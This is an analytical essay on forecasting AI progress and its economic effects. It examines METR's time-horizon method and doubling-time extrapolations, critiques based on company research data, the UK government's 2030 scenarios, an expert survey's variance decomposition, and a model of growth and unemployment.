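Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al. (2025) describe METR's method, which requires a set of tasks, the time humans take to complete each one, and a way to turn a model's successes and failures into one number.

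METR (2026) released the current task set, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), in January. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, drawn from RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST, and a batch of short software problems. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the answer.

METR measures how long a task takes people by paying professionals to do it as fast as they can, with much the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses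 expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the fit is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

p = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t)),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes, H is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI formula. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is H divided by 2^(1.39/β). If H is 16 hours and β is 0.7, for example, the model should succeed on 89% of two-hour tasks and 11% of 128-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about four hours. A flatter curve with the same H would have a shorter 80% horizon.

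The method only makes sense if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, but the prediction is far from perfect. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on the older tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore partly reflects which tasks a model can do, and only partly how reliably it does them.

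The human times also come from people who are new to the task. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would need less time, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Witkin concludes that METR's test provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a program scores them, no other people or AI agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom do lasting damage. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group.

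Part of this criticism is hard to dispute, since METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Unrealistic tasks make it hard to say what a given time horizon means for real work. They would make the trend wrong only if AI were improving faster on tidy tasks than on real ones, and in 2025 nobody had the data to check that.

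### Doubling times between 89 and 197 days

The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart of horizons against release dates. Its slope depends on which years and tasks METR includes. The table gives the doubling times, in days, that METR calculated in January 2026, and the growth that the newer figures would imply.

| Models since | Old tasks (TH1) | New tasks (TH1.1) | Growth a year, new tasks |
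|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time. Switching to the new tasks shortens it by a further fifth for recent years, but seems to make no difference to the full period. The stability of the top row is less reassuring than it looks, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and kept their old values at the start of the line.

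The change of tasks increased the measured growth between an early version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the old tasks, their horizons were 5.4 and 289 minutes, a difference of 5.7 doublings. On the new tasks, they were 3.5 and 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. Because the models are the same, the extra 0.8 of a doubling comes entirely from how METR measured them. Moving the tests to different software had a smaller effect, though not a negligible one for individual models. On identical tasks, it lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164.

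METR considers the new tasks an improvement but thinks their range of difficulty is slightly different, and so produces a slightly different trend. The new doubling time since 2023 falls just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weaker support than it sounds because, as METR points out, the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks were already in the old set. METR published the 88.6-day figure, which gives the earliest dates, without a confidence interval.

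On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in the regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking on extreme slopes. The correction lowered the horizons of some recent models by as much as 20%. The penalty can matter because the strongest models succeed on most of the tasks, so their curves cross 50% beyond most of the data. Suppose a model solves 75% of eight-hour tasks and the test has hardly any longer ones. With the same results, the curve reaches 50% at 24 hours if β is 0.7 and at 37 hours if β is 0.5. The correction changed the doubling times much less than the horizons themselves, since 20% is only a third of a doubling and the trend line covers about eight doublings since 2024.

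More long tasks would help, but only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had people do only five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Doubling the number of long tasks lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its horizon to 2.3 times, but the gain lasted only about a month. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, the top of which is 5.5 times the estimate.

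Twelve hours was also twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which had led two months earlier, and many people took it as a sign that AI progress was speeding up. METR staff urged caution, and David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

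By August, METR had published no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity and its policy of publishing only estimates it is confident in. Because the strongest models are now the hardest to measure, this policy could leave the fewest data points where the trend is rising fastest.

### From 12 hours to a working year

Kokotajlo now thinks an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000 / 12), or 7.4 doublings. The next table extends the trend from the release of Opus 4.6 at each of METR's three doubling times, first using the central estimate of 12 hours and then both ends of the interval.

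| Doubling time | From 12 hours | From 5 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | November 2027 | March 2028 | April 2027 |
| 130.8 days | September 2028 | March 2029 | November 2027 |
| 196.5 days | January 2030 | September 2030 | September 2028 |

With the central estimate, the choice of starting year moves the date by more than two years. Uncertainty about a single model moves it by another eleven months if growth is fast and two years if it is slow. The columns for 5 and 66 hours somewhat exaggerate the effect of this uncertainty, because a line fitted to many models doesn't depend only on the last one.

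Such dates lack most of what a forecast needs, though people often cite them as forecasts in arguments about AI timelines. They have no stated milestone, because nobody has said that 50% success on well-specified software tasks would be enough to replace a workforce. Kokotajlo requires 80% success, which takes longer to reach. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. A working year is nine doublings from there, which moves the three dates to around mid-2028, mid-2029 and the start of 2031.

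The calculation also leaves out the causes of the growth. Horizons grew because companies spent more on computing power, found better algorithms and did more reinforcement learning, and extrapolating by date assumes that these continue at the same combined pace. It also doesn't allow for an increase in the growth rate itself. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But the doubling times in the table get shorter as the starting year gets later, which a single steady rate can't produce.

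Finally, METR has no 2,000-hour tasks, so it could not confirm that a model had reached such a horizon. The extrapolation is mainly useful for testing how sensitive a forecast is to the assumed doubling time. A forecast date for automated coding that depends on the trend but doesn't state the doubling time could be off by two years for that reason alone.

### METR's longer and messier tasks

On November 20, METR published a large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Nikola Jurkovic, one of the colleagues, also co-wrote the forecast published with *AI 2027*, so the people who measure the trend overlap with those who extrapolate it.

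The new tests include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This allows a rough check on the January trends. Starting from 12 hours in February, the 88.6-day trend predicts 62 hours by September, when Astra came out, the 130.8-day trend about 37 hours, and the 196.5-day trend about 25. A 40-hour working week is closest to the 130.8-day trend's prediction. But the tests have changed again, and with an error as large as the one METR gives for Opus 4.6, any of the three trends could fit.

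If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026, they will reach 2,000 hours in May 2028. This date, based on METR's newest figures, is about six months later than the one given by its fastest trend from January, although most of the coverage focused on continued exponential growth.

METR also gave the models work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the difference between these results and the gains on verifiable tasks. It works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and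 is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm.

These results matter differently for each of the AI Futures milestones because an Automated Coder mostly needs skills that a program can check, while a Superhuman AI Researcher also has to choose which experiments are worth running, which is much closer to designing an evaluation. A trend in coding horizons is weak evidence of how long the step between the two will take.

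### What the capabilities index adds

Epoch AI's index measures the pace of AI progress without relying on human task times. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's research, cites Epoch's estimate that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

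Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 130 days at 14 points a year and every 111 days at 16.4 points a year. These doubling times almost exactly match METR's trend since 2023 and its new 3.6-month figure, respectively. The 88.6-day doubling time would require nearly 21 points a year, and the 196.5-day doubling time about 9.

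The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had already tested, and an index that tracks horizons will roughly reproduce their average trend. The index still helps test the two extreme doubling times. If the horizons of released models had sped up to doubling every 89 days, the index should have risen faster than either Epoch or OpenAI measured.

The trend may be different for unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's in-house models rule out that interpretation. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own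 development?*. The trends for released models and for one company's internal models can both be correct, so forecasters have to specify which one they are extending.

### Naam's case from real research work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks all of these charts are misleading. He argues that forecasters should replace benchmarks with the data companies now publish on how AI performs on their own researchers' work. From OpenAI's figures he calculates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, after raising the number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Google's figures give nine minutes. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

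His larger claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend or *AI 2027* predicts. Google has published data for only one period, so this part of his argument relies only on OpenAI's data.

The two claims would affect forecasts very differently. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real horizons grow as fast as METR's but start five doublings behind, each milestone arrives 22 months later at 130.8 days per doubling, or 15 months later at 88.6. That is a significant correction, but it wouldn't move a forecast from 2028 to 2050. If real horizons also grow more slowly, the delay has no fixed limit.

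Some of the difference in level comes from whose working time is measured. METR times newcomers, while the OpenAI and Google figures are for work inside those companies. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Applying the full factor of ten shrinks the gap between the ECI estimate and OpenAI's figure from 33-fold to about 3-fold, which is less than two doublings. He is right that this still leaves part of the gap unexplained.

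The claim about growth looks weaker on OpenAI's own numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can convert these rates into approximate horizons if all tasks in each group are assumed to have the length at the middle of its range.

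| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness, β | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

So in the same data, the time horizon grows quickly at 50% success and very slowly at 80%. The curve of success rate against task length flattened because agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 50% horizon doubles every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend since 2023. If these trends continue, the 50% horizon will reach a working year in late 2030 and the 80% horizon will reach it around the end of 2046.

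Neither date deserves much confidence, because each line depends on two points seven months apart and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the tasks that produced them. The 16-minute result agrees with Naam's figure partly by luck, since he adjusted his upward. But the calculation explains how he could find such slow progress in a report that OpenAI presented as evidence of rapid progress.

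An 80% horizon on real work is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of requests fail because they were unclear or a tool broke, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam tried to correct for this and says his conclusions hardly change. But the size of the correction is a matter of judgment, and a small change in it would move the 80% horizon a lot.

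The tasks may also have changed. iXBT reports OpenAI's warning that staff may give the agents different work as the agents improve. Success rates will overstate the AI's ability if researchers give it only the easy requests, and understate its progress if they delegate harder work as their trust grows. The mix of tasks strongly affects the overall rate, because the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, which is the main reason to keep using them to measure trends.

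Epoch's tests support Naam's claim that there is a gap between models' benchmark scores and their performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes trying six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A single round of tests can't show whether the gap is growing.

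A forecaster should probably use METR's trend to estimate how fast AI improves on checkable tasks, and company data to estimate how much of that improvement reaches real work. Naam's 80% figures matter more to someone who needs dependable AI, such as a company that wants to replace its coders, than to someone whose researchers can check the agents' work and discard half of it.

### The British government's scenarios for 2030

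Planners who don't want to rely on one trend can use a set of scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science published such a set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It replaces a set from 2023, and departments are supposed to test their policies against it.

For the 2023 version, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and chose five major uncertainties, including capability, safety and international relations. It gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The procedure resembles the one the Centre for Future Generations used. For the update, the team made job losses a separate uncertainty, rewrote the evidence and scored the scenarios on five-point scales.

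| Trajectory | What AI can do by 2030 | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks and beats them in some fields | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Progress takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

The five scenarios thus contain only three paths for capability. Slow Burn and Open Frontier differ mainly in how widely people use AI and how much harm it does, and the two middle scenarios differ mainly in what happens to jobs and profits. The fastest path has one scenario, in which companies race each other and neglect safety. Organizers of a climate intercomparison would try to vary one thing at a time, but this set has no fast scenario with secure systems, so a department can't separate the effects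 of very fast progress from those of a race.

The office gives no probabilities for its scenarios and says that estimating them was outside the project's scope. The fact that two of the five scenarios have slower progress therefore doesn't imply a 40% chance of it. The scenarios assume that the British government takes no action, so that departments can test their own policies against them.

The office uses METR's trend as evidence of how fast AI has improved. It writes that horizons rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. But GPT-4 already had a horizon of about four minutes when it came out in March 2023, and counting from then gives one doubling every 4.7 months. Both rates fit METR's data. The office adds that the test covers one kind of task at partial reliability, and that the results don't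 imply AI can work as independently on other kinds of task.

The events of 2026 don't rule out any of the three trajectories. METR's November results make it hard to argue that progress had already slowed by then, but a slowdown could still begin in 2027. Under slower progress, the office expects AI to outperform people on a minority of cognitive tasks, which isn't obviously wrong as a description of late 2026. Models handle week-long software tasks, but they fail to design a useful evaluation and fall short of Epoch's standard for its own staff.

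If the pace halved from September 2026, horizons would double every 7.2 months. Starting from 40 hours, they would still reach almost 1,900 hours, nearly a working year, by January 2030. The slowdown would be obvious on a chart, but the trend alone can't be used to determine whether AI would then be ahead of people on only a minority of cognitive tasks. That depends largely on how coding ability carries over to other work.

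The Take-Off scenario is close to the AI Futures Project's TED-AI, and both descriptions use the word "virtually" without defining it. Take-Off would require AI to master the judgment tasks that models failed in November. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development makes Take-Off by 2030 easier to imagine, but time horizons on checkable tasks don't show that this speedup is happening.

### When the trend under all the scenarios changes

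Many planners build low, middle and high cases around a central trend. Suppose a team in February 2026 starts all three cases from a horizon of 12 hours. The middle case follows METR's trend, the low case grows at half that pace, and the high case grows at twice that pace. The table shows the horizon each case reaches at the start of 2030, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Trend the team uses | Low | Middle | High |
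|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 150 hours | 1,800 hours | 140 years |
| 130.8 days | 530 hours | 11 years | 22,000 years |
| 88.6 days | 1.6 years | 420 years | 29 million years |

If the team uses the trend since 2019 in one edition and the trend since 2024 in the next, its new low case ends up ahead of its old middle case. A department that had prepared for steady progress would then find that the new slow scenario is faster than the progress it had expected. This could happen even if nothing about AI had changed between the two editions, because METR's three doubling times all come from the same announcement.

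The width of such a set is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty. The low and high cases reflect uncertainty about whether the trend will continue, but not about what the trend is. Tebaldi and Knutti made a similar criticism of the spread of climate models. Nobody can say what the table's 22,000-year task would be, so the high case also stops describing anything long before 2030.

The Government Office for Science avoids most of this by describing what AI can do in 2030 instead of fixing a growth rate. If METR revises its trend, the scenario descriptions can stay the same, and planners only have to reconsider how likely each scenario is. The labels are less stable because the office defines slower, continued and accelerated progress relative to current trends. At 88.6 days per doubling, "continued" progress might well take AI past the middle trajectory and into Take-Off. Departments would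 do better to rely on the descriptions of ability than on the labels, and to record which doubling time they assumed when they judged a scenario likely.

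## Economists and AI experts forecasting under the same AI scenarios

Scenarios are more useful for comparing forecasters if each forecaster also states how likely every scenario is and what would follow from it. The British government's scenarios include neither. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked for both in a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. The survey used scenarios to separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about how a given level of capability would affect the economy.

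The sample is small and limited to people willing to complete a long survey. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. They then removed those who didn't meet their criteria. The economists who took part were younger, more European and less cited than those invited, but reweighting them by experience and continent changed the results only a little. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 worked on AI policy.

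### The three scenarios

Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030. These are some of the abilities in the descriptions:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Surpasses every freelance engineer |
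| Physical work | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | Washes dishes as fast as people and drives anywhere they can | Helps in any home or factory in the world |

Respondents had to treat the scenarios as descriptions of what AI could do, not how widely it was used, since regulation, habit or technical problems could delay adoption. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Because AI might progress quickly in one field and slowly in another, respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the best overall match.

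On average, economists assigned a 38.6% probability to the slow scenario, 47.4% to the moderate one and 14.0% to the rapid one. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public 18.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, puts the AI experts' combined probability for moderate or rapid progress at 62%, one point above the economists'. The two groups therefore expected about the same pace on average, but individual forecasts varied widely, with the middle half of AI experts giving the slow scenario between 16.5% and 60%.

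### Growth and employment with and without conditions

Everyone forecast the American economy twice over, first with no condition attached and then under each scenario. The table shows each group's median.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly GDP growth** | | | | |
| 2025 to 2029, no condition | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025 to 2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
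| 2045 to 2049, no condition | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045 to 2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| **Adults working or seeking work** | | | | |
| 2030, no condition | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 2030, rapid scenario | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| 2050, no condition | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The economists thought that even AI able to outdo people at most mental and physical work would add less than one percentage point to growth this decade. In their written reasons, they noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise measured productivity, and they cited shortages of chips and power, an aging population and trade wars. Their unconditional forecast of 2.5% growth was still fairly optimistic, since eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and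 colleagues compare it with are between 1.9% and 2.1%.

Economists expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6% in early 2025 whatever happens to AI, mainly because the population is aging. To estimate AI's contribution, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario's 55.0% in 2050 with the slow scenario's 59.2%, a difference of 4.2 points, or about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. Economists expected unemployment to rise only from 5% to 6% in 2030 under the rapid scenario. Many more people could still lose work, because those who stop looking for a job no longer count as unemployed.

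The ranges around these medians are wide. For 2025 to 2029, the median economist gave an 80% range of 1.0% to 4.0% growth without assuming a scenario, and 1.2% to 5.5% under the rapid scenario.

### What each part of the variance measures

Karger and colleagues then asked how much of the spread in these forecasts comes from the pace of AI and how much from its economic effects. They measured spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because it can be split into parts that add up to the total. They fitted a bell curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, then pooled the curves. They had collected low and high forecasts only for the rapid scenario and for the unconditional case, in which no scenario is assumed, so they treated slow and moderate as one scenario and calculated its spread from the rapid and unconditional forecasts.

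The pooled forecasts for 2025 to 2029 have a standard deviation of 1.49 points, and so a variance of about 2.23. It divides as follows:

| Part | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | How unsure each economist is about growth even if told which scenario happens | 78.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | How far the economists' expected growth rates differ under the same scenario | 16.1% |
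| Uncertainty about the scenario | How unsure each economist is about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | How far the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario differ | 0.3% |

The last two rows add up to the 5.2% of variance between scenarios. Almost all of this is each economist's own uncertainty about the pace of AI. Disagreement among economists about the pace makes up only 0.3% of the total variance. Karger and colleagues compare that 0.3% with the 16.1% and conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects.

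Both of the last two parts also depend on how much the scenario matters for growth. If p is an economist's probability for the rapid scenario, and G is the difference in average expected growth between that scenario and the other one, then

uncertainty about the scenario = average of p(1 − p) × G²

disagreement about the scenario = variance of p × G².

### A case with two economists

Suppose two economists each think a slow and a fast scenario are equally likely. Both expect 2% growth in the slow one. In the fast one, the first economist expects 3% and the second expects 5%. Both give every forecast a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

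Their uncertainty within a scenario contributes a variance of 1.5², or 2.25. Their disagreement within a scenario contributes 0.5, which is the average of zero in the slow scenario, where both forecast 2%, and 1.0 in the fast one, where each forecast is one point from their average of 4%. The difference between scenarios contributes 1.0, because the average forecasts of 2% and 4% are each one point from the overall mean of 3%. The total variance is 3.75.

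The last 1.0 is all uncertainty, because the economists give the same probabilities. Now suppose the first economist gives the fast scenario 20% and the second gives it 80%.

| | Both give 50% | One gives 20%, the other 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 2.25 (60%) | 2.25 (53%) |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 0.50 (13%) | 0.32 (8%) |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 1.00 (27%) | 1.08 (25%) |
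| Disagreement about the scenario | 0 | 0.61 (14%) |

Disagreement about pace is now larger than disagreement about growth within a scenario, though neither economist has changed a growth forecast. Disagreement within a scenario has shrunk because the method weights each economist's growth forecast by the probability that economist gives the scenario. In the fast scenario, the second economist's forecast therefore counts four times as much as the first's, which raises the average growth forecast for that scenario to 4.6%.

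### Testing the conclusion about economic effects

The same formula shows why disagreement about pace contributes so little of the variance in the survey's growth forecasts. The published shares imply that G is about one point and that the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario have a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. An economist who doubles the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 28% raises expected growth by only 0.14 points. If the economists thought rapid AI would add about seven points to growth instead of one, the same spread of probabilities would contribute as much variance as their disagreement about effects.

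Economists disagree about the pace of AI, but this has little influence on their growth forecasts because on average they expect the effects to be small. The 0.3% is therefore not evidence that they agree about the pace. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters. One expects 8% growth under rapid progress and gives that scenario a 40% probability, while the other expects 6% growth and gives it a 10% probability. In this example, disagreement about pace accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for 3%.

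Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario also hides some disagreement about pace. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 16.8% and 60%, and the median growth forecast is 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Separating the two would probably move one or two percentage points of the variance from effects to pace. Pace would then account for several times its current 0.3%, but still much less than effects.

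Karger and colleagues dropped mathematically inconsistent forecasts, including 7% of economists' and 22% of AI experts' forecasts for this question. An economist's forecast could be inconsistent if it gave rapid progress a high probability but gave too narrow a range for growth when no scenario was assumed. The check may have removed some of the people who most expected rapid progress.

Respondents may also have interpreted the scenarios differently. The descriptions combine research, coding and robotics, and the rapid scenario has no upper limit. One economist may imagine AI that barely qualifies as rapid, while another imagines AI that is far more capable. Their growth forecasts will differ because they assume different capabilities, but the split counts this as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is minor, because respondents who departed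 from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster mental progress and slower robotics. Those respondents could still have departed from the descriptions by very different amounts.

The problem is worse for the forecasts for 2050, since the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Disagreement within a scenario makes up 11.6% of the variance in economists' forecasts of labor force participation for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050. For AI experts it rises from 15.5% to 61.7%. Some of the increase surely comes from disagreement about how fast AI will develop in the two decades after 2030. The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 have the opposite problem, because that period ends a year before the date of the scenarios. An economist could expect rapid AI to have large effects but think most of them would come after 2029.

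The scale may also be too slow to separate people who expect very fast progress. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of all one-day freelance coding jobs by 2030. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the survey closed, nominally exceeds that already with its 12-hour time horizon, though freelance work is messier than METR's tasks. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 for an Automated Coder would expect the software part of the rapid scenario years before 2030, and could not indicate how much further AI might go by then. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their rapid scenario may not represent the most extreme views in the industry.

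The differences between groups are better evidence for their conclusion. For 2045 to 2049, AI experts' median growth forecast is 0.5 percentage points above the economists' when no scenario is assumed and 1.8 points above it under the rapid scenario. If the two groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI will progress, assuming the same scenario should have brought their forecasts closer. Different expectations about AI after 2030 could explain part of the gap, but probably not why it more than tripled.

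The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 from a collection of published forecasts, finding that forecasters disagreed about future AI capabilities but largely agreed on the economics. Both findings can hold because they concern different people. Cunningham's collection includes AI company insiders who expect double-digit growth, while Karger and colleagues had few such respondents. Their conclusion is reasonable for the economists they surveyed, although comparing 16.1% with 0.3% exaggerates it.

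### Three AI paths through one economic model

A survey with shared scenarios gives everyone the same AI scenarios and compares their views of the economy. Korinek, Jones and colleagues instead ran three AI scenarios through a single economic model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. They give no probabilities for the scenarios and say that none is a prediction.

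In the model, AI affects a share *m* of all tasks in the economy, people use it in a share *d* of the cases where they could, and each use raises productivity by *a* (on a logarithmic scale, so 0.45 means 57%). The rise in output depends mainly on the product *m* × *d* × *a*. AI also moves workers out of office, sales and professional jobs, and those who can't quickly find other work become unemployed. All the scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimates of 0.14 for *m* and 0.10 for *d*.

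| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects, m | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Use where it is possible, d | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain from each use, a | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Uses that replace the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
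| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The columns differ only in their inputs, but capability isn't the only input that changes. The product m × d × a is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, because m is 2.5 times as large, d is 3 times as large and a is about 2.7 times as large. If m reached its extreme value while d and a stayed at their modest values, the product would be 0.03, well below the substantial scenario's 0.054. So in this model, AI could affect half of all tasks by 2030 without much effect on growth, which is close to what the surveyed economists expected of rapid progress.

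The two studies measure growth differently. Korinek and colleagues report growth in the single year before 2030, by which time it is accelerating. Their output figures imply average growth from 2025 to 2029 of about 2.3% a year in the modest scenario, 3.6% in the substantial one and 7.6% in the extreme one. On this measure, the economists' forecast of 3.3% for the rapid scenario is slightly below the substantial scenario, although they were asked to imagine AI at least as capable as in the extreme one. They also forecast a one-point rise in unemployment, close to the 0.8 points in the substantial scenario.

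Slow adoption may not fully explain such a low forecast. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24% of work hours in 2030. In the model, people use AI for 12% of tasks in the substantial scenario and 30% in the extreme one. Counting hours with some AI help is a looser measure than counting tasks done with AI, but the economists seem to expect fairly wide use and a small gain from each use. Researchers could check this by asking economists to forecast the two separately.

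Korinek and colleagues came close to doing so with the public. In August 2026 they surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. They then ran each person's answers through the model, using values from the substantial scenario for inputs the survey didn't cover. The median result was 5.3% growth in the year before 2030, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. But when Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth for 2025 to 2029, the median answer was 2.4%, about what one would expect without AI. The superforecasters' inputs to the Direct Approach produced the same kind of gap. The two public surveys sampled different people several months apart, and only 3,259 adults answered all the questions required to run the model, so some of the gap between the surveys may have other causes.

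All three scenarios come from one model, so they also share its assumptions. One is how easily the economy can add computers and other capital. Across the range that Korinek and colleagues tested, output in the extreme scenario rises by 21% to 43%. Another is how fast wages adjust. With fully flexible wages, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario is 2.6% instead of 17.9%, but their wages end up 42% below the path without AI instead of 11.5% below.

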